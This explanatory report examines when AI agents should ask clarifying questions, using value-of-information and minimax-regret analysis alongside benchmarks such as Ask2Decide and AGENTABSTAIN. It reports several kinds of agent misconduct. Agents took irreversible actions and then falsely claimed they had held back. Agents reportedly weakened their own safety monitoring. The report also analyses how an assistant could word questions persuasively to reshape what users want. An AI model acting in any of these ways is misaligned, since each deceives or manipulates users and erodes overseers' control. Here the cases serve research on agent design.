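The formula for EVSI assumes that the unknown θ exists before the question and stays the same afterwards. If a question helps to form the preference, θ becomes a new preference, θ′. Write a(y) for the act the assistant chooses after the reply y. The apparent gain from asking then has two parts:

gain = [ E{ U(a(y), θ′) } − maxₐ E{ U(a, θ′) } ] + [ maxₐ E{ U(a, θ′) } − maxₐ E{ U(a, θ) } ]

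The first part is the ordinary EVSI for the new preferences. The second is the change in utility from changing what the user wants, which would occur even if the assistant ignored the reply.

The flight example shows why the second part is dangerous. A neutral question with a perfectly reliable answer is worth 21 points. Suppose the assistant words the question so persuasively that every user becomes price-minded. It then books flight A for everyone, and the average utility rises from 76 to 100. This apparent gain of 24 points is larger than the neutral question's, although the reply contains no information. Price-minded users are easier to please with these flights, so an assistant that counts both parts has a reason to talk people into caring about price.

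Counting only the first part removes that incentive, but it also ignores the benefit of explaining something useful. A better standard is what the user would want after seeing the relevant facts on both sides. That preference doesn't depend on how the assistant words its question, so the usual EVSI formula applies again, with the informed preference as the unknown. CoShop makes a similar assumption, since each simulated shopper has one right item from the start and only has to discover which features matter. Real people may not have a single informed preference, because their view can depend on which facts they hear first.

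Builders can measure how much wording affects replies by randomly assigning users different versions of the same question. If 70% of users choose the cheaper flight when the question mentions price first, and 50% do when it mentions travel time first, at least a fifth of the replies depend on the wording. The assistant should then treat a reply as weaker evidence of what the user prefers, show price and travel time together, and make the booking easy to change.

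## Planning tasks in which the worth of each missing fact is known

In most of the tests described so far, researchers could only estimate a question's value, because it depended on guessed probabilities or unmeasured preferences. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, avoid this problem with Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and rostering nurses. The benchmark hides facts about a day's work, and an optimization solver, a program that finds the best plan under given constraints, calculates how much each hidden fact matters.

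The agent is a language model that can use a solver. It receives a short request and the organisation's records. The operator, a person or another language model, has notes on facts that are missing from the records or recorded incorrectly, such as a truck that broke down this morning or a nurse's certificate that has lapsed. The agent questions the operator, who can send up to 15 messages, and then submits a plan. The agent is told that the first plan it submits will count as the one carried out. A program scores the plan against the true facts.

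The operator answers only questions about specific objects, such as when vehicle 1 must return. Otherwise the agent could ask for "any other constraints" and receive every note at once. The rule makes the benchmark test how well the agent chooses questions, but it is artificial. A real dispatcher would probably answer the open question, and it might well be the best one to ask.

### The loss of the safest plan

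The judge gives the best possible plan a loss of 0 and an infeasible plan, one that breaks a constraint, a loss of 1. For other plans, the loss is the fraction by which they fall short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. Write ℓ(x) for the loss of plan x. The regret of a hidden fact h is then

Δ(h) = minₓ max{ ℓ(x) if h is false, ℓ(x) if h is true }

An agent that hasn't asked about h has to choose one plan for both cases. The formula finds the plan with the smallest worst-case loss.

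In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides for two vehicles and tries to keep the total distance short. According to the records, vehicle 1 has until 11:40 to return, but today it has to be back by 10:00. A plan that relies on the later time is infeasible if the earlier limit applies. Bringing the vehicle back by 10:00 makes the safest plan 35.3% longer than the best plan without that limit, so its regret is 0.353.

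Regret also depends on what else the agent knows. Tang and colleagues calculate it once for an agent that has only the records and once for an agent that knows all the other hidden facts.

| Hidden fact | Regret alone | Regret with the other facts known |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
| No passenger may ride for more than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 | 0 | 0 |

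Once the agent knows the other facts, the early return adds only 0.7% to the distance. The ride limit changes nothing by itself but adds 14.1% when the other facts hold. As with the dinner guests, valuing facts one at a time can therefore mislead. Tang and colleagues call the limit on vehicle 2 a twin. It looks as important as the limit on vehicle 1, but the same plan is best with or without it. Of the benchmark's 235 hidden facts, 95 are twins.

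### Regret compared with EVPPI

Unlike regret, EVPPI, the expected value of learning one unknown exactly, requires a probability for each possibility. Suppose the early return has probability q. An agent that ignores that possibility loses q on average, and one that uses the safest plan loses 0.353 × (1 − q). The EVPPI is the smaller of these two losses. It is 0.02 when q is 2% and 0.18 when q is 50%, and it peaks at 0.26 when q is about 26%. The regret is 0.353 for every value of q.

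Regret is always at least as high as EVPPI measured on the same scale, because the average of two losses can't exceed the larger one. If a single fact doesn't matter in combination with others, an agent can therefore skip the question about it when the regret is below the question cost, whatever the probabilities are. High regret is a weaker reason to ask, since the fact may be very unlikely.

The two measures can also lead to different choices. In the flight example, booking A for a time-minded user loses 70 points, and booking B for a price-minded user loses 40. Booking B therefore has the smaller worst-case loss, although booking A has the higher expected utility when 70% of users are price-minded. If the assistant may choose at random, booking A 36% of the time reduces the worst-case average loss to 25.5 points, which is also the highest EVPI for this decision under any prior.

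Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, put a value on further research by using this link between regret and the least favourable prior. Their A-value is the cost at which a follow-up study stops being worthwhile, judged by the worst case. Analysts can calculate it from an estimate and its standard error. Across 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, the median A-value was about $3,500 for a $10 million rollout, but the mean was $310,000 because a few programmes had very uncertain effects. A follow-up study costing $500,000 would have been worthwhile for three of the 42.

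A method that takes its prior from the other programmes can reach the opposite conclusion about the programmes with the most uncertain estimates. When an estimate is imprecise, the method relies mostly on the prior, so more data seem unlikely to change its recommendation. This is sensible if the programmes are alike, but the worst-case approach is safer if they aren't.

### A higher price that is not worth asking about

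Another task is to find the most profitable blend of ingredients for a sweet factory. Two prices have risen since somebody last updated the records, and both rises reduce the profit the factory can make.

| | Best profit with the true price | Best profit if the old price still held | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose syrup | $2,800 | $3,250 | 0 |
| Maltose | $2,800 | $5,110 | 0.093 |

The higher price of glucose syrup reduces the best profit by $450, but the same blend is best at either price. The factory loses the $450 whether or not the agent asks, so the question is worth nothing. The maltose price changes the best blend, but its regret is only 0.093. Although the best profit falls by 45%, most of that fall is also unavoidable. An agent that asked about whatever affected profit most would therefore overrate both questions.

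### Asking until the worst case is acceptable

Researchers used regret to decide what to ask people about their preferences long before Ask2Decide. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006), the system keeps the set of all utility functions that fit the user's answers. It recommends the minimax-regret option, which has the smallest worst-case loss relative to any other option under any of those functions. If that loss is too large, the system asks another question.

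Suppose flight B saves four hours and costs £60 more than flight A, and the assistant knows only that the user values an hour at between £5 and £30. Flight B is worth between £40 less and £60 more to the user than A. Booking B could lose the user up to £40 and booking A up to £60, so an assistant that minimises the worst-case loss would book B. If it asks whether an hour is worth more than £20 and the user says no, it switches to A, which can now lose at most £20. Asking about £15 would be better, because the flights are equally good at that value and either answer reduces the possible loss to zero.

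Boutilier and colleagues compared two ways of choosing questions. One halves the largest remaining gap in what the system knows about the user. The other starts from the recommended option and the rival that could beat it by the most, and asks about the preference that contributes most to the difference. The second way needed far fewer questions in practice. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) tested similar methods on a car rental problem with about 61 billion possible configurations. With simulated users, most of the methods reduced the worst-case loss from 0.30 to 0.05 in under 40 questions. That is a strong result for a problem of this size, but 40 questions is more than most people would answer when renting a car.

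*RIGA* (2023) describes a stopping rule in which the system asks questions until the minimax regret falls below a chosen tolerance. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses the same test for learning reward functions. The rule suits new services that have no credible prior, and decisions where avoiding a bad outcome for one person matters more than achieving a good average. The prenatal program limited the average loss, whereas a minimax-regret tolerance would have limited the loss for every woman whose preferences were in the set, provided her answers were correct.

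Expected value is the better guide when the probabilities are reasonably well known, because regret gives remote possibilities as much weight as likely ones. If the designers widened the range to £300 an hour to be safe, booking A could lose £1,140. The assistant would then book the expensive flight for any user it hadn't questioned, even if almost nobody valued an hour at more than £30. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) offers a compromise in which the system averages each option's loss against each rival over a probability distribution, then judges the option by the largest of these averages.

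*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a limit on regret for one set of policies (the options being compared) generally doesn't carry over to another set. For example, an assistant that asked only enough questions to choose between two flights may have to ask more when it books a hotel.

### How four models did

Tang and colleagues ran each model on all 43 tasks, once with the facts hidden and once with every fact supplied at the start. Depending on the model, the first plan was infeasible on 5% to 28% of tasks when the model had the facts from the start, and on 58% to 98% when it had to ask for them.

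| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per task | 8.2 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| First plan infeasible | 58% | 79% | 81% | 98% |
| Average loss, facts supplied | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Average loss, first plan | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Average loss, final plan | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Facts that matter, uncovered | 52% | 39% | 43% | 3% |
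| Twins uncovered | 41% | 32% | 38% | 0% |

On the 16 easiest tasks, the models made almost no errors when they had all the facts, so nearly all their losses came from facts they didn't find out. The 17 tasks in the main group of larger problems were also hard to solve, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had an average loss of 0.59 on them even with every fact supplied.

The three models that asked regularly uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins. The gap is small, and each model's 95% intervals for the two rates overlap. The gap disappeared on the 17 larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions per task but uncovered 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins.

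Even an ideal agent would ask about some twins, however. Before asking, it doesn't know that vehicle 2's limit is 10:40. A limit of 9:30 might have changed the plan, so the question could have a positive EVPPI even though the actual answer has a regret of zero. Tang and colleagues calculate most regrets from only the recorded value and the true one. They don't report how an ideal agent would do, so nobody knows how large the gap could be.

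An agent could choose better questions by using its solver before it asks. It could move vehicle 1's return time forward in steps to see when the best plan changes, then do the same for vehicle 2. It would ask first about the vehicle whose return time affects the plan more. Tang and colleagues suggest a question-asker guided by regret as a baseline but haven't tested one. They are still working on the benchmark, and these results come from a single run per task.

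### Why a corrected plan can hide poor questioning

If the operator rejects the first plan, the agent can revise it up to twice. These revisions fixed many plans. Every model except GLM-5.3 Flash ended with an average loss of 0.13 or less on the 16 easiest tasks, but all four models still ended with losses of 0.77 to 0.82 on the 17 larger tasks.

The agent learns from a rejection that the records are wrong somewhere, and often which part of the plan failed. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62. The other three models' first plans differed considerably in quality, with losses from 0.60 to 0.82, but their final plans were almost equally good. Tang and colleagues score the first plan separately because a score based only on the final plan would have made these three models look equally good at asking.

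A poor first plan does little harm if a dispatcher can correct it before any vehicle leaves, as with a flight booking that is easy to change.

### How people respond to a wrong plan

The operator in these runs was CalOp, a simulated operator that Tang and colleagues based on a study of 19 people. The participants played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. They weren't experts, so they received the hidden notes and could see a check of each plan against the true facts.

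After a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies omitted the fact that would have corrected it. A participant might say only that the plan wouldn't work. A default simulated user, a language model given the notes and a single prompt, omitted the fact in 7% of such replies. CalOp, another simulated user, omitted it in 48%. CalOp first picks a behaviour at random, with probabilities matching the rates observed in the human sessions, then selects the notes to mention, and then writes the reply.

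CalOp may still make the first plan harder to get right than people do. With human operators, 33% of first plans were infeasible, compared with 48% for the default simulated user on the same tasks. In a later comparison on 24 tasks, first plans were infeasible on 14 with the default user and on 16 with CalOp, so calibration moved the result further from the human one. The two comparisons used different tasks and solver settings, and a difference of two tasks could be chance. Even so, the range of 58% to 98% could be too high for real operators. Missing facts clearly did harm with people too, since only 6% of first plans were infeasible when the opening message included the participants' notes.

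Simulated users also differed from people in customer service tests. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 requests to an agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, which were more polite, gave more details at once and complained less. Telling one simulator how people behave made some of its behavior more realistic but lowered its overall score for similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6.

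Simulated users can make an agent look worse as well as better. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), an agent never succeeded on the hardest retail tasks with simulated users but succeeded 31% of the time with Americans. On moderately difficult tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users and 39% with people. The simulation's average error was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 percentage points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7).

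### EVSI from simulated replies

An agent that calculates EVSI from simulated replies will make the same errors. With the default simulated user, it would expect the correcting fact after 93% of wrong plans, but people supply it after only 57%. If a reply without the fact is worth nothing, the agent overestimates the value of the operator's reaction by about 63%.

An agent that relies on the default simulated user can ask too little before it acts. Suppose a plan is worth 100 points and there is a 30% chance that an unrecorded fact will ruin it. Asking first always reveals the fact but takes off 5 points, leaving 95. If the agent submits a draft instead, having the operator reject a bad one also takes off 5 points, and there is time for only one reply. With the default simulated user, the agent can expect 93 points after a rejection, before that deduction, so the draft is worth 70 + 0.3 ×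 (93 − 5) = 96.4 and the agent submits it without asking. With real people, it can expect only 57, so the draft is worth 70 + 0.3 × (57 − 5) = 85.6 and the agent should have asked. The mistake matters less if the agent can follow up a bare "no" with another question.

Simulated answers may also be too accurate. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites earlier research in which simulated participants answered more accurately than people. If simulated users answered the flight question correctly 95% of the time and real users 80%, the simulation would give an EVSI of 18.6 instead of 11.2.

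People can also stop answering earlier than a simulation assumes. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), researchers trained an assistant on simulated users and then tested it with people, who answered fewer questions with the trained assistant. The simulation's model of impatience wasn't designed to capture this pattern. The researchers suspect that people stop once they feel they have said enough. If so, an assistant that plans five questions would overestimate the value of the last few. Still, some of what the trained assistant learned from simulated users carried over to people.

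Builders can therefore use simulated users to develop an agent, but they should measure a few reply rates with real users. The most useful rates are how often people answer, how often their answers are right, and how often a complaint includes the reason. Since the errors differ between groups and between easy and hard tasks, one correction factor for all users won't be enough. Seventy-nine sessions were enough to show the difference between 43% and 7%, so a first check doesn't need to be large.

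## Agents on long tasks: when to interrupt a person

In Ask2Decide, an operator was available to answer the agents' questions. But an agent that repairs software or prepares a report may work for an hour while its user does something else. It can ask at any point, so it has to decide when to ask as well as what to ask.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook's email and calendar. When the user opened a message, LookOut used a model trained on about 1,000 example messages to estimate the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

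LookOut chose the option with the highest expected utility. The table gives invented utilities on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 100 | 20 |
| Ask | 80 | 70 |
| Do nothing | 30 | 90 |

If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, asking is worth 80p + 70(1 − p). Asking is worth more than doing nothing when p is above 2/7, or about 29%, and acting is worth more than asking when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. LookOut therefore only had to compare p with these two thresholds. Users could change the utilities or set the thresholds themselves.

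The thresholds depend on what the user is doing. If the user is absorbed in other work, so that an unwanted appointment window is worth 0 and an unwanted question 60, the thresholds rise to 38% and 75%. If instead every question were worth 15 points less than in the table, asking would never be best, and LookOut would act above 50% and otherwise do nothing.

Horvitz also measured how long several users read a message before they opened the calendar themselves. They spent longer on longer messages, up to a limit, so LookOut adjusted how long it waited before offering help. When it couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of picking a day. If the user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew it after a while.

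### Answers that arrive in the middle of a task

Each question from LookOut concerned one small action. But on a long task, an agent that hasn't asked keeps working from a guess, and the answer may come too late to help. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly answers lose their value.

One study used 84 requests with missing information, drawn from three sets of tasks. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks with software tools, TheAgentCompany of office work at a simulated company, and SWE-Bench Pro of repairs to real code. The missing information could be the goal (such as the file format the user wants), an input (where the data are), a constraint (which records to include) or background knowledge.

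The agents couldn't ask questions. The researchers inserted the missing fact as a message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." They did this after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the same model usually needed when the request was complete. For comparison, they also ran each task with the complete request and without ever supplying the missing fact. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did all the tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2 did only those in MCP-Atlas.

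The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing item | No answer | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, software tools | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, software tools | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, code repair | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, code repair | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
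| Constraint, code repair | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

In the tasks with software tools, learning the goal 10% of the way through was almost as good as having the complete request. By 30%, the answer had lost about three quarters of its value, and by 70% it had none. Answers about inputs were less valuable to begin with, partly because an agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can find it by searching the database.

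In code repair, answers lost value much more slowly. An answer about the goal at the 30% point kept nearly nine tenths of the value it had at 10%, and every kind of answer still helped at 90%. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which says any answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no answer. The clearest support for that claim is the 25% figure for inputs in the second row, and the gap between 25% and 33% is about two of the 28 combinations of task and model.

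The other rows are also based on few combinations, between 18 and 31 each. In the office tasks, the agents succeeded less than 30% of the time even with complete requests, so these tasks show little about timing.

### Work that has to be redone

Gulati and colleagues explain the decline by the work an agent has already committed to a guess. If V(t) is the value of an answer at time t and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing fact, they propose that

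V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

The choice of a file format affects almost everything that follows, so C rises quickly when the goal is missing. The location of the data affects fewer steps. The formula treats the affected steps as impossible to undo, but an agent can usually rewrite code, which may be why late answers still helped with code repair.

The researchers also counted the actions that the agent took before getting an answer but didn't take when it had the complete request. In the office tasks, these made up none of the work before the answer when it came at the 10% point, and 21.7% when it came at the 90% point. Some of those actions were useful exploration, so the figures are upper limits on wasted work.

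Asking at once isn't always best, because the agent may find the answer by itself. Suppose it can work for a while before asking. Let s be the chance that this work settles the question, c the question cost, q the chance that the agent's current guess is wrong, and w the loss if it has to redo the work. Waiting is better if

s × c > q × w

For example, suppose an agent has to write a quarterly report and doesn't know whether the user means calendar or fiscal quarters. It loses 5 points for asking a question and 1 point for each minute of work it has to repeat. It must spend ten minutes reading the company's files anyway, and there is a 50% chance that they contain the answer. Reading before asking therefore saves 2.5 points on average and adds no work. If the files don't help, the agent should ask before it builds the tables. If it instead built them for ten minutes on a guess with a 40%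 chance of being wrong, it would lose 4 points on average and learn nothing about which quarters the user meant.

When to interrupt also depends on the person's situation. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999), on email alerts, describes weighing the loss from deferring an alert against the loss from interrupting. If the user is in a meeting for the next 20 minutes and a question would lose 15 points now but 5 afterwards, waiting saves 10 points. If the agent builds tables in the meantime, waiting also loses 8 points, so it is better by only 2. If the agent can do something that doesn't depend on the answer, waiting loses nothing.

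### When models ask by themselves

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions in which three models could ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none, although the prompt included a warning that information might be missing. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude asked its first halfway through. By then, an answer about the goal had lost most of its value in the tasks with software tools.

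The researchers call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, but every request in these sessions lacked something, so asking in half the sessions isn't obviously too often. The sessions used only the office tasks, where answers about the goal made no reliable difference at any point, so they show that these models asked late but not how much that hurt their results. Claude completed 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 only 3%, so asking more often was not associated with better results.

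### What an interruption costs

Neither these experiments nor the tests of question-asking agents in earlier sections measured how much a question bothers the person who answers it. Gulati and colleagues cite two older studies of interruptions. Adamczyk and Bailey showed in 2004 that an interruption's effect on people's work depends on when it comes. The other study, by Mark, Gudith and Klocke in 2008, is titled "The Cost of Interrupted Work: More Speed and Stress". If people make up for an interruption by hurrying, measuring how long their work takes will miss much of the burden.

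Even without a measured cost, one can calculate how high it would have to be before a question stopped being worthwhile. Suppose a completed task saves the user 30 minutes. In the tasks with software tools, a goal answer at the 10% point raised the success rate by 38 percentage points, which is worth about 11 minutes. At 30% it was worth 3 minutes, and at 70% nothing. An early question about the goal is therefore worthwhile even if it takes the user several minutes to reply and return to their own work. The same question later on may not be. (These success rates allow three attempts, so the figures for a single attempt could differ.)

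### Knowing when not to act

An agent also has to recognise when it should stop. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. In each pair, the agent should carry out one version of the task and hold back on the other, by refusing or asking for clarification. The two versions differ in a single detail of the request, the tools or the data. In one pair, the agent has to confirm that a document is the approved 2024 version and then summarise it. It should hold back when the file is marked 2024 but the company's register gives 2025.

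An agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, the models were right 80.6% of the time when they should act and 59.1% when they should hold back. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting.

The models were no more careful when a mistake would change something. They declined or asked in 63% of the tasks that involved an action, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 62% of those that only required a report. Some problems become visible only after the agent starts work. In 74% of the failures involving such problems, the agent had seen the warning sign in a tool's output and carried on.

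Agents sometimes acted first and objected afterwards. In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing this out. Across all models, in 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it took an irreversible or otherwise critical action and then claimed that it had held back. GPT-5.1 did this in about 10% of the runs that involved such actions.

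The order of an agent's steps can matter as much as the questions it asks. Here, the agent would have avoided the problem by checking the new booking before cancelling the old one. If there is a 20% chance that rebooking is impossible, and the agent loses 100 points when it gives up the old reservation with no replacement, checking first saves 20 points on average. The agent has to check at some stage anyway.

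The benchmark counts both refusing and asking as holding back, so it doesn't show whether the agents asked good questions. The models date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### What developers tell their assistants

Developers have written rules for some of these decisions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells an assistant to agree with the user on a "scope of autonomy". The scope covers what the assistant may do, how much time and money it may spend, and when it must pause. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant lists its assumptions, including non-stop flights and a $4,000 budget, and asks the user to correct them. This combines several questions into one interruption, at the point when answers about the goal are most useful.

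Under the rules, the assistant should also prefer actions that are easy to reverse. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead. For small details, it should assume that the user wants what a reasonable person would want. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to approve everything automatically. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as partly a target, so it isn't evidence of what the models do.

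OpenAI's advice to developers has moved from discouraging questions to limiting them. The 2025 *GPT 5 prompting guide* suggested a prompt that tells the agent not to ask the user to clarify assumptions, "as you can always adjust later". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* suggested something close to a value-of-information rule, in which the agent asks the user when the missing information would materially change the answer or create a meaningful risk.

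According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra asks for clarification more often than earlier models, sometimes when users expect it to continue. The guide offers prompts to reduce this. One tells the model to finish all the work it is allowed to do before asking, so that the user has a concrete result to approve.

Finishing a draft before asking works well for requests for permission, since people can judge a finished draft better than a description. It works less well for questions about the goal, because by then all the work may depend on a wrong guess. Suppose a draft takes 20 minutes, each wasted minute loses 1 point, and asking a question loses 5 points. With a 5% chance of a wrong guess, finishing the draft first loses 1 point on average, so the agent should do that. With a 40% chance, it loses 8 points on average, so the agent should ask first.

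OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* recommends that the agent make reasonable, reversible assumptions and tell the user what they are. The agent should stop only if the task changes significantly, it can't continue, the user has to decide something, or the next step is irreversible or destructive. Developers can also let the agent send a question and keep working on parts that don't depend on the answer. The agent then doesn't have to wait, but the user still has to deal with the question.

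Permission is different from information, and an agent that infers permission can go too far. Under the prompt in the GPT-6 guide, an agent has permission if the task strongly implies it. ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that in October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

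### How often a coding agent stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, usually works for less than a minute before it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. By January 2026, however, the longest 0.1% of its turns lasted more than 45 minutes.

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The table gives the most common reasons for Claude's questions and for users' interruptions.

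| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
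| To get approval | 11% | They changed the requirements | 5% |

As users gain experience, they seem to shift from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and correcting it. In about 20% of sessions, new users let the agent work without approving each action, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

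These figures show how often Claude Code stopped, but not whether it stopped at the right moments. Claude classified the reasons itself, and nearly all the work was programming, where people can test a result before they rely on it. Users most often interrupted to supply context or corrections, which suggests that Claude Code didn't ask some questions it should have. If this reason accounts for 32% of interruptions among users of all kinds, they interrupted for it in roughly 2% to 3% of turns.

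### The case for asking little

The best argument for asking rarely is that most mistakes are easy to fix. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible, so an agent that took 500 actions in a day and asked only about those would stop about four times. An agent can often look up what it needs, and a user can correct a finished result faster than they could answer questions about it beforehand. Frequent questions also make people less careful.

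Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, five of them irreversible, and 5% of each kind rest on a wrong assumption. A reversible mistake loses 2 points, an irreversible mistake loses 200, and each question loses 1. A user who gets five approval requests catches 90% of the mistakes in them. A user who gets 100 requests approves most of them without reading carefully and catches half of the mistakes.

| Policy | Lost to questions | Lost to mistakes | Total |
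|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| Ask before every action | 100 | 29.8 | 129.8 |
| Ask before irreversible actions | 5 | 14.5 | 19.5 |

In this case, asking about every action is worse than asking about none, and it prevents less harm than asking only about the five actions that matter. The argument for asking little therefore applies only to reversible actions.

Whether to act before asking also depends on how likely the user is to notice a mistake. In the flight example, if changing a wrong booking lowers the user's utility by 10 points and they notice the mistake with probability v, booking first is worth 76 + 18v, compared with 92 for asking. Asking is better when v is below about 89%. The refund period for a ticket also ends at some point. The agent should therefore state its assumptions where the user will see them, while there is still time to change the result.

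Finally, the agent has to recognise which actions are irreversible. If it recognised only half of them in the example, the total loss would double to 39.5 points. This is a concern because the models Liu and colleagues tested held back no more often when an action would change something than when it would not. Builders can reduce this risk by listing the commands that send, pay, publish or delete, and having the surrounding software require approval for them regardless of the model's output.
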